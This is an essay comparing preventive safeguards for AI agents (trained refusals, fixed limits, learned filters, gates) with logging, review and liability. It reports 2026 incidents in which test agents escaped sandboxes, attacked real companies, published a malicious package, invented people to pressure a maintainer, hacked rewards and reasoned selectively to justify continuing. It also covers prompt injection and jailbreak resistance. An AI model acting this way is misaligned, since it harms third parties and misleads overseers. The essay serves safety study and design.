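# Securing AI behaviour: built-in limits compared with accountability after deployment

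## Prevention before the act and accountability after it

People who build or regulate AI systems can keep those systems within the rules in two broad ways. They can prevent a forbidden act by training the model to decline it, fixing in software what the system can do, or screening outputs and actions before they take effect. Or they can let the system act and hold those responsible to account for the result afterwards, through records, review and the law of damages. Most organisations do some of each, and the practical question is how far they can rely on each.

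That question became more pressing once language models began to act as well as write. An *agent* is a model that can use tools, such as a mailbox, a payment service or a command line, to work through a task step by step with little human input. A user can ignore a wrong answer in a chat window, but if an agent emails a customer's medical history to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends email and transfers money for its user. It must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, pay any one recipient more than a set amount in a day, or send anything after the user revokes its access. Software can check the last two rules exactly, by adding up payments and looking for a revocation flag. The rule on personal data is harder to check, because a person or a machine has to judge whether a text contains any,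 and either will sometimes be wrong. An identity number has a recognisable format, but "the patient in bed four" may identify a person just as well.

### The mechanisms

A *trained-in refusal* is a disposition to decline certain requests or actions. The developer creates it by training the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. If the training has worked, the assistant declines when a user tells it to email the customer list to a competitor. Nothing outside the model would stop the email if the model wrote the command to send it.

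A *fixed limit*, also called a hard runtime constraint, is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Examples include permissions, spending caps and the *sandbox*, an isolated computer that confines whatever the agent runs on it. The payment rule works well as a fixed limit. A short program tracks the total sent to each recipient each day and rejects any transfer that would exceed the cap, however urgent the model says it is.

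The operator needs a *learned filter* for the rule on personal data. This is a second model or classifier that assesses an output or action in real time and can block it. Learned filters and many fixed limits operate at a *gate*, the point where the system allows, blocks or changes a proposed action before it takes effect. Changing the action can be the most useful option. For example, a gate might remove the attachment from an email and let the rest through.

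A filter makes two kinds of error. Its *miss rate* is the share of real violations that it lets through, and its *false-block rate* is the share of permitted acts that it stops. Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 emails in a month and 20 of them would break the rule on personal data. A filter with a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 1% lets through one of the 20 and stops about 100 harmless emails. The operator can move the threshold to reduce either rate, but this usually raises the other.

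Those figures apply only to mail that passes through the filter. *Coverage* is the share of a system's actions that a safeguard can check or a log can record. If a tenth of the assistant's mail leaves by an unfiltered route, and violations are spread evenly across the routes, about three of the 20 get out instead of one. The spread may be uneven, because anyone who wants to get data out will look for an unmonitored route.

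Accountability starts with the *log*, a stored record of what a system received, reasoned, did and had permission to do. For many current models, the log can include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. In *post-hoc review*, people or other models examine logs after the system has acted. Reviewers can find the leaked email, warn the customer and show the operator what to fix.

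*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm caused. It falls on a company or a person, never on the software, so it can change an agent's behaviour only through the people responsible for the agent. A firm that expects to pay for leaked data has a reason to buy a better filter beforehand, so liability can also prevent harm indirectly. This effect is weaker if the firm is *judgment-proof*, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award.

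A safeguard is a gate if it can stop an action before it happens, and a form of review if it operates afterwards, however quickly. A monitor that reads the assistant's emails as they go out and pages an engineer ten seconds later is a form of review, because the emails have already been sent. If the operator sets up the same monitor so that each email is held until it has been checked, the monitor is a gate.

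### Two meanings of architecture

People discussing prevention often describe safety as part of a system's "architecture". The word can mean the model's weights or the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. The difference has large practical consequences.

A disposition in the weights is present in every copy of the model and can apply to situations that no programmer thought to list. But nobody can tell from the weights what the model will decline, so testers have to estimate it from samples of behaviour, and the developer has to train the model further to change it. A rule in the harness is code that an auditor can read. It applies the same way every time, but only to the cases its author included, and an operator can switch it off in a moment, for good reasons or by mistake. Learned filters also sit in the harness, where someone can disable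 them, but their verdicts come from trained weights, so their limits are just as uncertain.

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, concludes that the model alone is not the safety boundary, and that assurance requires examining the whole system: model, harness, credentials, networks, monitors and the people in charge. A sound refusal is of little use if another component exposes an unsafe tool. Prompt instructions about which systems are off limits constrain nothing until someone translates them into permissions and network routes. The argument seems right, and it challenges the habit of calling a model "safe" or "unsafe" without mentioning what it was connected to.

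### Five types of failure

Safeguards differ a good deal in what they catch, so it helps to separate the ways in which an agent can go wrong.

*Misuse by the user* is the most familiar case. The person giving the instructions wants the forbidden result, and the problem is that the system obeys. In May 2026, Google said it had found evidence of AI helping a group of attackers who were planning a large operation around a previously unknown software flaw (Fortune, 2026).

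*Planted instructions* let a third party steer an agent without the user's involvement. An agent reads emails, web pages and shared files, and a command hidden in any of them can have the same effect as a command from its user. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The data-security company Varonis built a test agent, gave it a mailbox of synthetic business data and sent it one plain email. According to The Hacker News, the agent forwarded mock cloud-service keys and a fake customer file to an outside address. Developers can patch some weaknesses of this kind. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) records three flaws in Google's Gemini products that exposed users' location and saved information, all since patched. The weakness Varonis found has no such patch, so the remedy is to limit what the agent can do on its own.

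An *honest error* needs no bad intention from anyone; the assistant gets a fact wrong but would have acted properly with the right one. For example, it might confuse two customers called Martin and send one the other's bank details.

*Pursuit of the assigned task by forbidden means* is stranger, because the goal itself is legitimate. For example, a user tells the assistant to pay an invoice today, but the invoice exceeds the daily cap, so the assistant sends the excess through a second recipient who can pass it on. Each transfer is under the limit, but together they defeat its purpose. When this happens in training or testing, researchers call it *reward hacking*, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) defines as completing tasks in unintended ways that bring higher rewards or make rewards easier to get. This behaviour doesn't require a hostile aim. As Raftari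 points out, a system that is capable enough can do severe harm by persisting in a narrow goal.

Finally, there is *diffuse harm*, which is visible only across many cases. For example, the assistant might handle refunds for a shop and take a day longer, on average, over requests in clumsy English. No single refund breaks a rule, so a gate that checks one payment at a time has nothing to block. To detect the delay, someone has to compare thousands of refunds.

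The types can be hard to distinguish in practice. An observer who sees only the outcome may be unable to tell whether the AI made an honest error or used forbidden means. The incidents of 2026 showed that a developer with the full transcript can also misjudge this.

### When conditions change

A safeguard that works in testing may fail in use because the conditions there differ from those it was built and tested for. This difference is called *distribution shift*. It takes three forms, which need different remedies.

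The simplest case is *unfamiliar inputs*. For example, a filter trained to spot personal data in typed English emails might be given photographs of handwritten forms, or text in Tagalog. The meaning of the rule hasn't changed, and more varied training examples would probably help.

They would not help with a *changed meaning of the rule or situation*, where the inputs look the same but the right verdict has changed. If a supplier on the approved list is sold to a competitor, an email to it that was proper last week is now a leak. Raftari gives a starker example from security testing, where the same attack can be authorised against a simulated target and unauthorised against a real one. An agent cannot tell which it is facing just because it can reach the machine over the network. A fixed limit has the same weakness, since the software will keep enforcing the list as it stood before the sale.

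*An adversary who adapts* studies the safeguard and alters the attack until it passes. Ray shows why a measured error rate gives little protection against such an adversary. An operator can set a filter's threshold on known examples and derive a bound on its miss rate, but the bound holds only if violations in use resemble those in the sample. An attacker who rewords a message until the filter scores it as harmless deliberately breaks that condition, so the 5% in the earlier example does not predict the miss rate for mail written to evade the filter. A payment cap does not have this weakness, because wording does not change the sum, though an attacker may still look for a kind of payment that the program does not count.

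Review after the fact is subject to all three forms too, but it has the advantage of using information that was not available at the gate. For example, a reviewer who learns on Thursday that the supplier changed hands on Monday can recheck the week's mail with that in mind.

### The test incidents of 2026

Developers and outside testers regularly measure how well a model can attack computer systems. They usually run a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the tester hides secret information on a target machine and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it. Testers commonly switch off the filters that would block such work for an ordinary customer, because they want to see what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this as safe as long as the test stays contained. In 2026, agents running on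 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real outside systems from such tests.

Many of the cases involve one contractor, Irregular, which runs security tests for several developers. Its exercises were supposed to be closed to the internet, but a misconfiguration left them open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the boundary everybody relied on was missing. In its prompts, Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope.

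Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The later account adds that it deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it recognised the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January.

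Google's case became public later, with much less detail. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini gained access to three companies' systems in May, during an Irregular test with the same two faults: unintended internet access and a fictional company with a real company's name. Gemini reportedly took no information, and Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately". Raftari at least partly disagrees, noting that the model stopped only after it had gained access. Google had published no technical report when Raftari wrote, so outsiders could not check the account or see which safeguards were running. OpenAI's models also got out through Irregular's environment. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of them had exploited a real website, with no known effect beyond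 that site's own data.

In the most serious case, in July, agents in an internal OpenAI test circumvented a sandbox that the company had tested and validated. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and credentials. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that they reached other third parties as well. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were less likely to refuse cyber tasks and ran without the classifiers that customers' versions have. The tests also ran without the chain-of-thought monitors that OpenAI uses elsewhere in the company.

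In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately let agents go online to fetch tools and disabled their cyber classifiers. The limit on the agents was mainly wording in a prompt. The institute named the networks they could attack but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. As OpenAI relayed, two of them involved its GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without authorisation. The other 17 involved another developer's models.

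In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because the models had false information about where they were and kept describing the internet as simulated in their reasoning text. It withdrew that interpretation in September. After testing the models' dispositions more closely, it concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task, with Mythos 5 the worst case. It also regretted having used what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. The incidents that the company had first described mostly as honest error now look, in part, like pursuit of the task by forbidden means. OpenAI's case is a clearer example of such behaviour. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came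 from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

These events are poor evidence about everyday use. The testers had instructed the models to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely without that instruction. Much of the public record also comes from the companies involved. But the events are unusually informative for comparing safeguards, because so many were missing at once. Anthropic's models ran without a network boundary or the usual classifiers and monitoring. The only preventive safeguard left was the models' safety training, which did not stop the attack in most of the runs.

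Accountability came much faster in some cases than in others. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it within days, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. Google's incident took about four months to become public, and Anthropic's January incident, which a first search of the transcripts had missed, took about eight. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July account, the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything, and victims who do not know of a breach cannot bring a claim.

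## Refusals trained into the model

Developers consider safety training important even when other safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly deployed at that point, calls alignment the "primary lever" against model misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. *Alignment* here means the fit between a model's dispositions, including its trained refusals, and what its developer intends.

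### From a written policy to a disposition

A developer starts by writing a plain-language policy on what the model should decline, what it should help with and when it should ask. For the email assistant, the policy might forbid sending a customer's personal data to strangers but allow the user's own phone number in a signature.

Staff or other models then write example responses that follow the policy, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Developers can also add some of this material earlier, during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes adding more pretraining material about the risks of unauthorised access and destructive actions.

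Imitation works best on requests that resemble the examples. To train the model beyond those examples, developers use *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several responses to one request, a grader (often another model given the policy) scores each one, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Suppose the assistant responds eight times to a request to leak a customer list, and declines twice. If declining scores 1 and complying scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A common training method makes responses that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely, so after many rounds the assistant usually declines.

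The developer then tests the model before release. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical document released with the model, OpenAI says it runs its main safety tests without the outside safeguards that customers' versions have, to see how the model behaves by itself. These tests use hard cases from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also measures how often the model refuses legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would pass any test for harmful answers.

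### What earns the reward

If the grader scores only the final answer, the model can learn to produce whatever looks good in an answer. Anthropic ran into this in February 2026 while training its model Mythos Preview, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic rewarded the model for honesty, and the model learned to earn the reward by adding excessive disclaimers. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

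Another approach is to train the model to reason about the policy before it answers, using examples in which the reasoning identifies and applies the relevant rule. OpenAI says this kind of reasoning helps its models follow specific guidelines and resist attempts to bypass safety rules. For example, a model that has learned to check whether an email identifies someone is more likely to catch "the patient in bed four" than one that has only learned what a bad email looks like.

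Scoring the reasoning is risky, though. A model trained to write reasoning that scores well may learn to leave out its real reasons, which makes the reasoning useless for monitoring the model. Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought out of training for this reason, but found that misconfigurations had let it into a fraction of its runs. It is probably safer to let the model reason first, then score only what it finally says or does.

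In training for *safe completions*, a grader checks whether the response contains anything the policy forbids, so refusing is only one way to pass. If a user asks the assistant to send a patient's file to an outside consultant, a model that can only comply or refuse will do nothing useful. A model trained for safe completions could draft the email with an anonymized summary and explain what it left out. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones. These two goals conflict when a model relies on blunt refusals. The difficulty is now in grading, because the grader has to judge whether the helpful part is really harmless. For agents, OpenAI scores the actions as well as the final message, because an assistant that sends the file and then declines the request has failed.

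The boundary can also vary with the user. OpenAI trained Astra to be more conservative with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits on some subjects when it believes the user is under 18.

### Why the result is a probability

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and, usually, picking one at random according to those probabilities. Training changes the probabilities but doesn't add a fixed rule, so a forbidden response becomes rare but not impossible. The model can refuse a request one time and comply with the same request the next.

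Reinforcement learning also becomes less effective as the model improves. If the assistant now leaks the list once in 10,000 tries, a batch of eight responses will contain a leak about 0.08% of the time. In nearly every batch, all eight responses score the same, so none beats the average and the weights don't change. Developers can search for requests that still cause failures, but they can't try everything that users will send.

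Anthropic's study of its incidents suggests that chance can play a large part in whether a model holds back. In one incident, the company's internal research model stopped attacking an outside system when it recognised a real company's name. Researchers studied this by *resampling*, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded run to see what it does this time. When they restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the re-runs, so the original restraint may have been luck rather than good judgement.

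Nobody knows what the model would have done over a longer period. It would probably have stopped eventually if each decision to continue were largely independent of the last, but it might have continued indefinitely if the decisions were strongly correlated.

### Rewards for forbidden shortcuts

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models better at ordinary tasks, rewarding them for completing each task. This can undo safety training when a model can complete a task by doing something it was trained not to do.

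OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent explored the machine, gave itself administrator rights and used them to change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending it test inputs and observing the outputs. Instead, it got into the place that held the original and copied the answer. Both agents earned a positive reward, so training made such behaviour more likely.

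OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning text from its training runs and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had increased during one run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Cheating also rose in the runs leading up to the incident. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common but became more serious. Most of the cheating was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training.

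A rising rate in one run doesn't prove that the reward caused the later intrusion. An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to showing causation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments (practice tasks with their tools and graders) where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face scenario, Anthropic found that the model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models ever did.

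That model's training contained far more flawed tasks than a normal model's would, but normal training also has some. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Automated monitors had already flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false positives.

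Developers can also reward restraint directly. Anthropic has environments in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure. It trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with a few early environments of this kind and one without, and chose the one without. The company had weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, perhaps partly because it was also penalized for needless clarifying questions. Its alignment scores were only slightly worse.

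Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left those environments out to avoid laziness, and no longer believes that they did much to cause it. Leaving them out also made the model somewhat less safe. In a later comparison, the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against about 2.8 for a version trained with more of these environments.

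### Unfamiliar requests and long tasks

Training a model to refuse a request does not guarantee that it will refuse when the inputs differ from those in training, so the developer has to test each language separately, as well as photographs and unfamiliar tools. OpenAI found that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on harmful requests that combine text and images. The exception was a decline on hateful content that was not statistically significant.

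For agent tasks, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted serious violations. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account by the security company Socket, reports 34 violations for Astra and 73 for Sol, or roughly 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. In one case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to bypass a safeguard.

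Astra had fewer violations than Sol overall, but it received more flags for searching for credentials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. In its simulations, Astra attempted these attacks without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

A model can also lose track of a boundary over a long conversation. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra in conversations about violence and self-harm where no single message reveals what the user intends. The evidence from long agent runs is less encouraging. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the recording of the Mythos 5 incident, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the most recent item in its context, but in 55% after it had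 taken one more turn and 40% after three. Three turns are a small part of the incident runs, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI also found that its agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they could work.

### When the same act becomes a violation

An agent that strays from a capture-the-flag exercise onto the open internet no longer has permission to attack. It has to notice this and change its behaviour, and Mythos 5 largely failed to do either.

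To test whether the model could recognise that the system was real, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way, described 72% as part of a simulation, and did not address the question for the rest. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

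The researchers then added signs that the systems were real, such as certificate details, just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of re-runs it still looked for a simulated place to upload it.

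These results count against the idea that Mythos 5 was simply mistaken about where it was, since it acted much the same when it acknowledged that the target might be real. They don't establish that it knowingly lied. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described their question as private, compared with 13% when they didn't. Tools for reading its internal activity picked up weak signs of doubts missing from its reasoning text, but Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive. Its training may have contributed to the behaviour, because many training environments are simulations and a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right.

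To compare more models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 (31%) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (33%). Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight models tested, at 12%.

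It is hard to know what these rates imply for real use, because Anthropic used an automated auditor that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and it doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in practice. The exercise was also a simulation, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating this. A harmful act in a test environment that looks fake may reflect nothing worse than a correct guess. Anthropic still finds the behaviour concerning, because a model may not always be able to tell a simulation from real use.

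The UK institute's tests of July 2026 avoid that problem because the agents had live internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks, ten of which included unsanctioned actions on the real internet. One of the ten was among 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among 43 runs of Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused.

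Nine runs in 43 is about a fifth, well below the 82% in Anthropic's replication, but the tasks differed and the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left. Faulty prompts also led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its scope. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed for the intended solution. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

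The institute explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions about how to behave online. In effect, the testers had relied on the dispositions the models had learned in training instead of explicit rules.

### Attackers who adapt

A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers, then tests them partly with attackers that it kept out of training. Some of these use fixed prompts, and others adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI found that Astra resisted both types better than earlier models did, which suggests that it learned to do more than recognize known attacks. But the adaptive attackers came from OpenAI's own exercises, and outsiders may devise different attacks.

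For those adaptive attacks, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. This is sensible because an attacker who fails can usually try again. The company's figures for planted instructions are averages over single queries, and the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.21%, that chance is about 19% over 100 attempts and 88% over 1,000.

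Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a trick the model recognises should do worse. Still, a resistance rate of 99.79% may not be enough for a mailbox that anyone can write to.

### Cases no rule foresaw

A trained disposition is unreliable, but it can catch problems that fixed limits miss. Suppose a user asks the assistant to forward a supplier's invoice to the accounts team, and the invoice mistakenly includes a stranger's medical diagnosis. A payment cap or an approved list would not prevent the disclosure, but a well-trained model may notice the diagnosis and suggest removing it.

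In the incident transcripts, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness blocked the command. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's systems. When Anthropic gave its internal research model an approved way to end an impossible task, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone in every re-run. Both models could recognise a good reason to stop, but in the original runs the harness gave them no working way to do so.

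Claude Opus 4.7 responded to information about permission. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In unmodified re-runs, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. The rate hardly changed when researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old. When they added a notice to the site's output stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, even though nobody had written a rule about such notices. In most of the remaining cases, the model read information without changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

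Yet the model's reasoning text considered who owned the system, or whether the model had authorisation, in only 1.5% of re-runs. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it had no permission. It could make the right judgement when prompted, but an agent working alone for hours has nobody to prompt it.

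### Tests before release

Developers have to decide from test results whether a model is fit to release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on that basis in September 2026. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

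Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two failings are worse together because an operator relies on accurate reports to find out that an agent has overstepped. The case also shows that a new model does not always behave better than the one before it.

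Anthropic's tests gave no comparable warning about Mythos 5. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, partly because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

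## Fixed limits on what an agent can do

A fixed limit works whatever the model tends to do, but only if software outside the model enforces it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a production database after its user had clearly told it not to change anything. The instruction was text in a prompt, and no access control enforced it. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. It is popular because anyone can quickly write any rule this way, including rules that ordinary access controls would have enforced properly.

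### One payment at the gate

Suppose the assistant is allowed to pay any one recipient up to $5,000 a day, and it decides to pay a supplier $3,000. The model can't move money itself. It writes a structured request that names the transfer tool, the recipient and the amount, and the harness runs the tool. The gate is code that the harness calls after the model writes the request and before the tool runs.

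The gate first looks up the stored history, here the supplier's total for the day. Ray's version of the rule takes the date from a trusted clock. If the supplier has already received $1,500 today, the new payment brings the total to $4,500, so the gate allows it and updates the record. A further request for $1,000 would bring the total to $5,500, so the gate blocks it and the total stays at $4,500. The gate could also substitute another action, such as a draft payment that waits for the user's approval, as long as the substitute also obeys the rules.

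A limit that depends on an agent's history only works if that history is accurate. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements, so an agent can't get a payment through by claiming that the user has confirmed it.

The operator also has to decide what happens if the gate breaks. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) sets out an open specification for payment limits and similar rules, under which the harness refuses the action if the authorisation service is unavailable. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) made the opposite choice for their experiments in *Reason Less, Verify More*, where the action goes ahead if a gate's code crashes. That avoids blocking legitimate work because of a programming error, but refusal seems the safer default for irreversible payments.

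### From permissions to data flow

The simplest fixed limits are permissions and sandboxes, but both are coarse. Permissions determine only whether an agent can use a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an agent acting on a planted instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message.

Policy languages let the operator set conditions on individual actions. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) describes several. A rule in AgentSpec combines a trigger, the conditions to check and the response if they hold. Progent's rules restrict which tools an agent can call and with what arguments, so an operator could allow transfers only to listed accounts. Progent can also use a language model to write new rules for each task.

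Some rules depend on what led to an action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give the example of an agent that reads a supplier's document containing a planted instruction, reads a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. Each step might be legitimate on its own. Their system, FORGE, records which messages and tool results could have influenced each later event. The operator's rule denies an external email if its history includes both untrusted input and sensitive data. The rule is written in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases, which can trace influence through any number of steps. FORGE assumes influence wherever it is possible, so it can block an email that contains nothing from the confidential file.

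CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, goes further by separating planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a message channel and tell him the meeting is at three. A *privileged* model, which works from the user's request, writes a short program to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the channel and returns an address. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it.

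An attacker who plants an instruction in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the text never reaches the model that writes the program. The attacker might still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. A rule can use the label to forbid sending anything to an address from an untrusted source, but the same rule would stop the assistant from writing to the real Bob if his address appeared only in the channel.

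Agents that work on a command line need a different approach, because one short command can start a script that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It observes which files the command reads and writes and where it tries to send data, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows all of them. If an agent copies a confidential inventory into a status report, the report inherits the confidential label, and an upload command that was previously allowed then fails.

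### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray proves which rules a gate can enforce exactly, meaning that it blocks every violation and never interferes with a run that obeys the rule. First, every violation must occur at a definite moment, after which nothing can correct it. Computer scientists call such a rule a *safety property*. Second, the gate must be able to recognise that moment from the history and the proposed action. The result builds on a theory of software monitors that Fred Schneider published in 2000.

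The payment cap meets both conditions. The violation occurs at the transfer that would take the total over the limit, and the gate can refuse that transfer. The transfers it allows therefore stay within the cap, and it never refuses a transfer from an agent that doesn't try to exceed the cap. The same reasoning applies to any rule that meets the two conditions, which proves half of the theorem.

An example from the other half is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the assistant pays on Monday and no confirmation has come by Tuesday, the rule isn't broken, because the confirmation could still arrive on Wednesday or next month. If it never arrives, the rule has been violated, but nobody could have detected the violation at any point.

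The gate has to allow or block the payment on Monday, before any confirmation arrives. Blocking it may interfere with an agent that was about to obey the rule, but if the gate allows it and no confirmation follows, the money has gone. A cleverer program would not help, because an agent that will obey the rule and one that will break it look identical when the gate decides. The same argument applies to every rule whose violations never show at a definite moment. Each step of a violating run could also be part of a permitted run, so a gate that leaves permitted runs alone has to allow every step of the violation.

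The proof depends on payments being irreversible. A monitor would enforce the rule if it could hold each payment until the confirmation came. An operator can often get the same protection by changing the rule to "no payment without an earlier confirmation", because a violation is then detectable as soon as the agent proposes an unconfirmed payment. A deadline for confirmation helps less, because it would establish when the violation occurred but the gate still couldn't make anyone confirm.

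Another option is to check the whole plan in advance. CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before any tool runs, so Nikolaou and colleagues can check that program against "eventually" rules. Their software, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of all its possible steps and branches. A *model checker* then searches the entire map for a route that breaks the rule. For example, it can reject a plan that opens a security ticket but has a branch that never closes it. The checker returns the route that breaks the rule, and the model can repair the plan. The agent must commit to a plan early, and CaMeLoT simplifies loops, which can lead it to reject safe plans. The check also shows only that the program attempts the required step, and the attempt may still fail.

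A violation of the rule on personal data occurs at a definite moment, when the assistant sends the email. But Ray's theorem also assumes that the gate has a correct yes-or-no answer to every question the rule depends on. Adding up payments gives such an answer, but no program can reliably tell whether a phrase such as "the patient in bed four" counts as personal data, so the gate's decisions are only as good as those of the person or model it relies on. Operators can often split such a rule, using code to block anything in the format of an identity number and a learned filter to handle the rest. Several policy languages allow this combination, and FORGE lets an author call a classifier from inside a rule.

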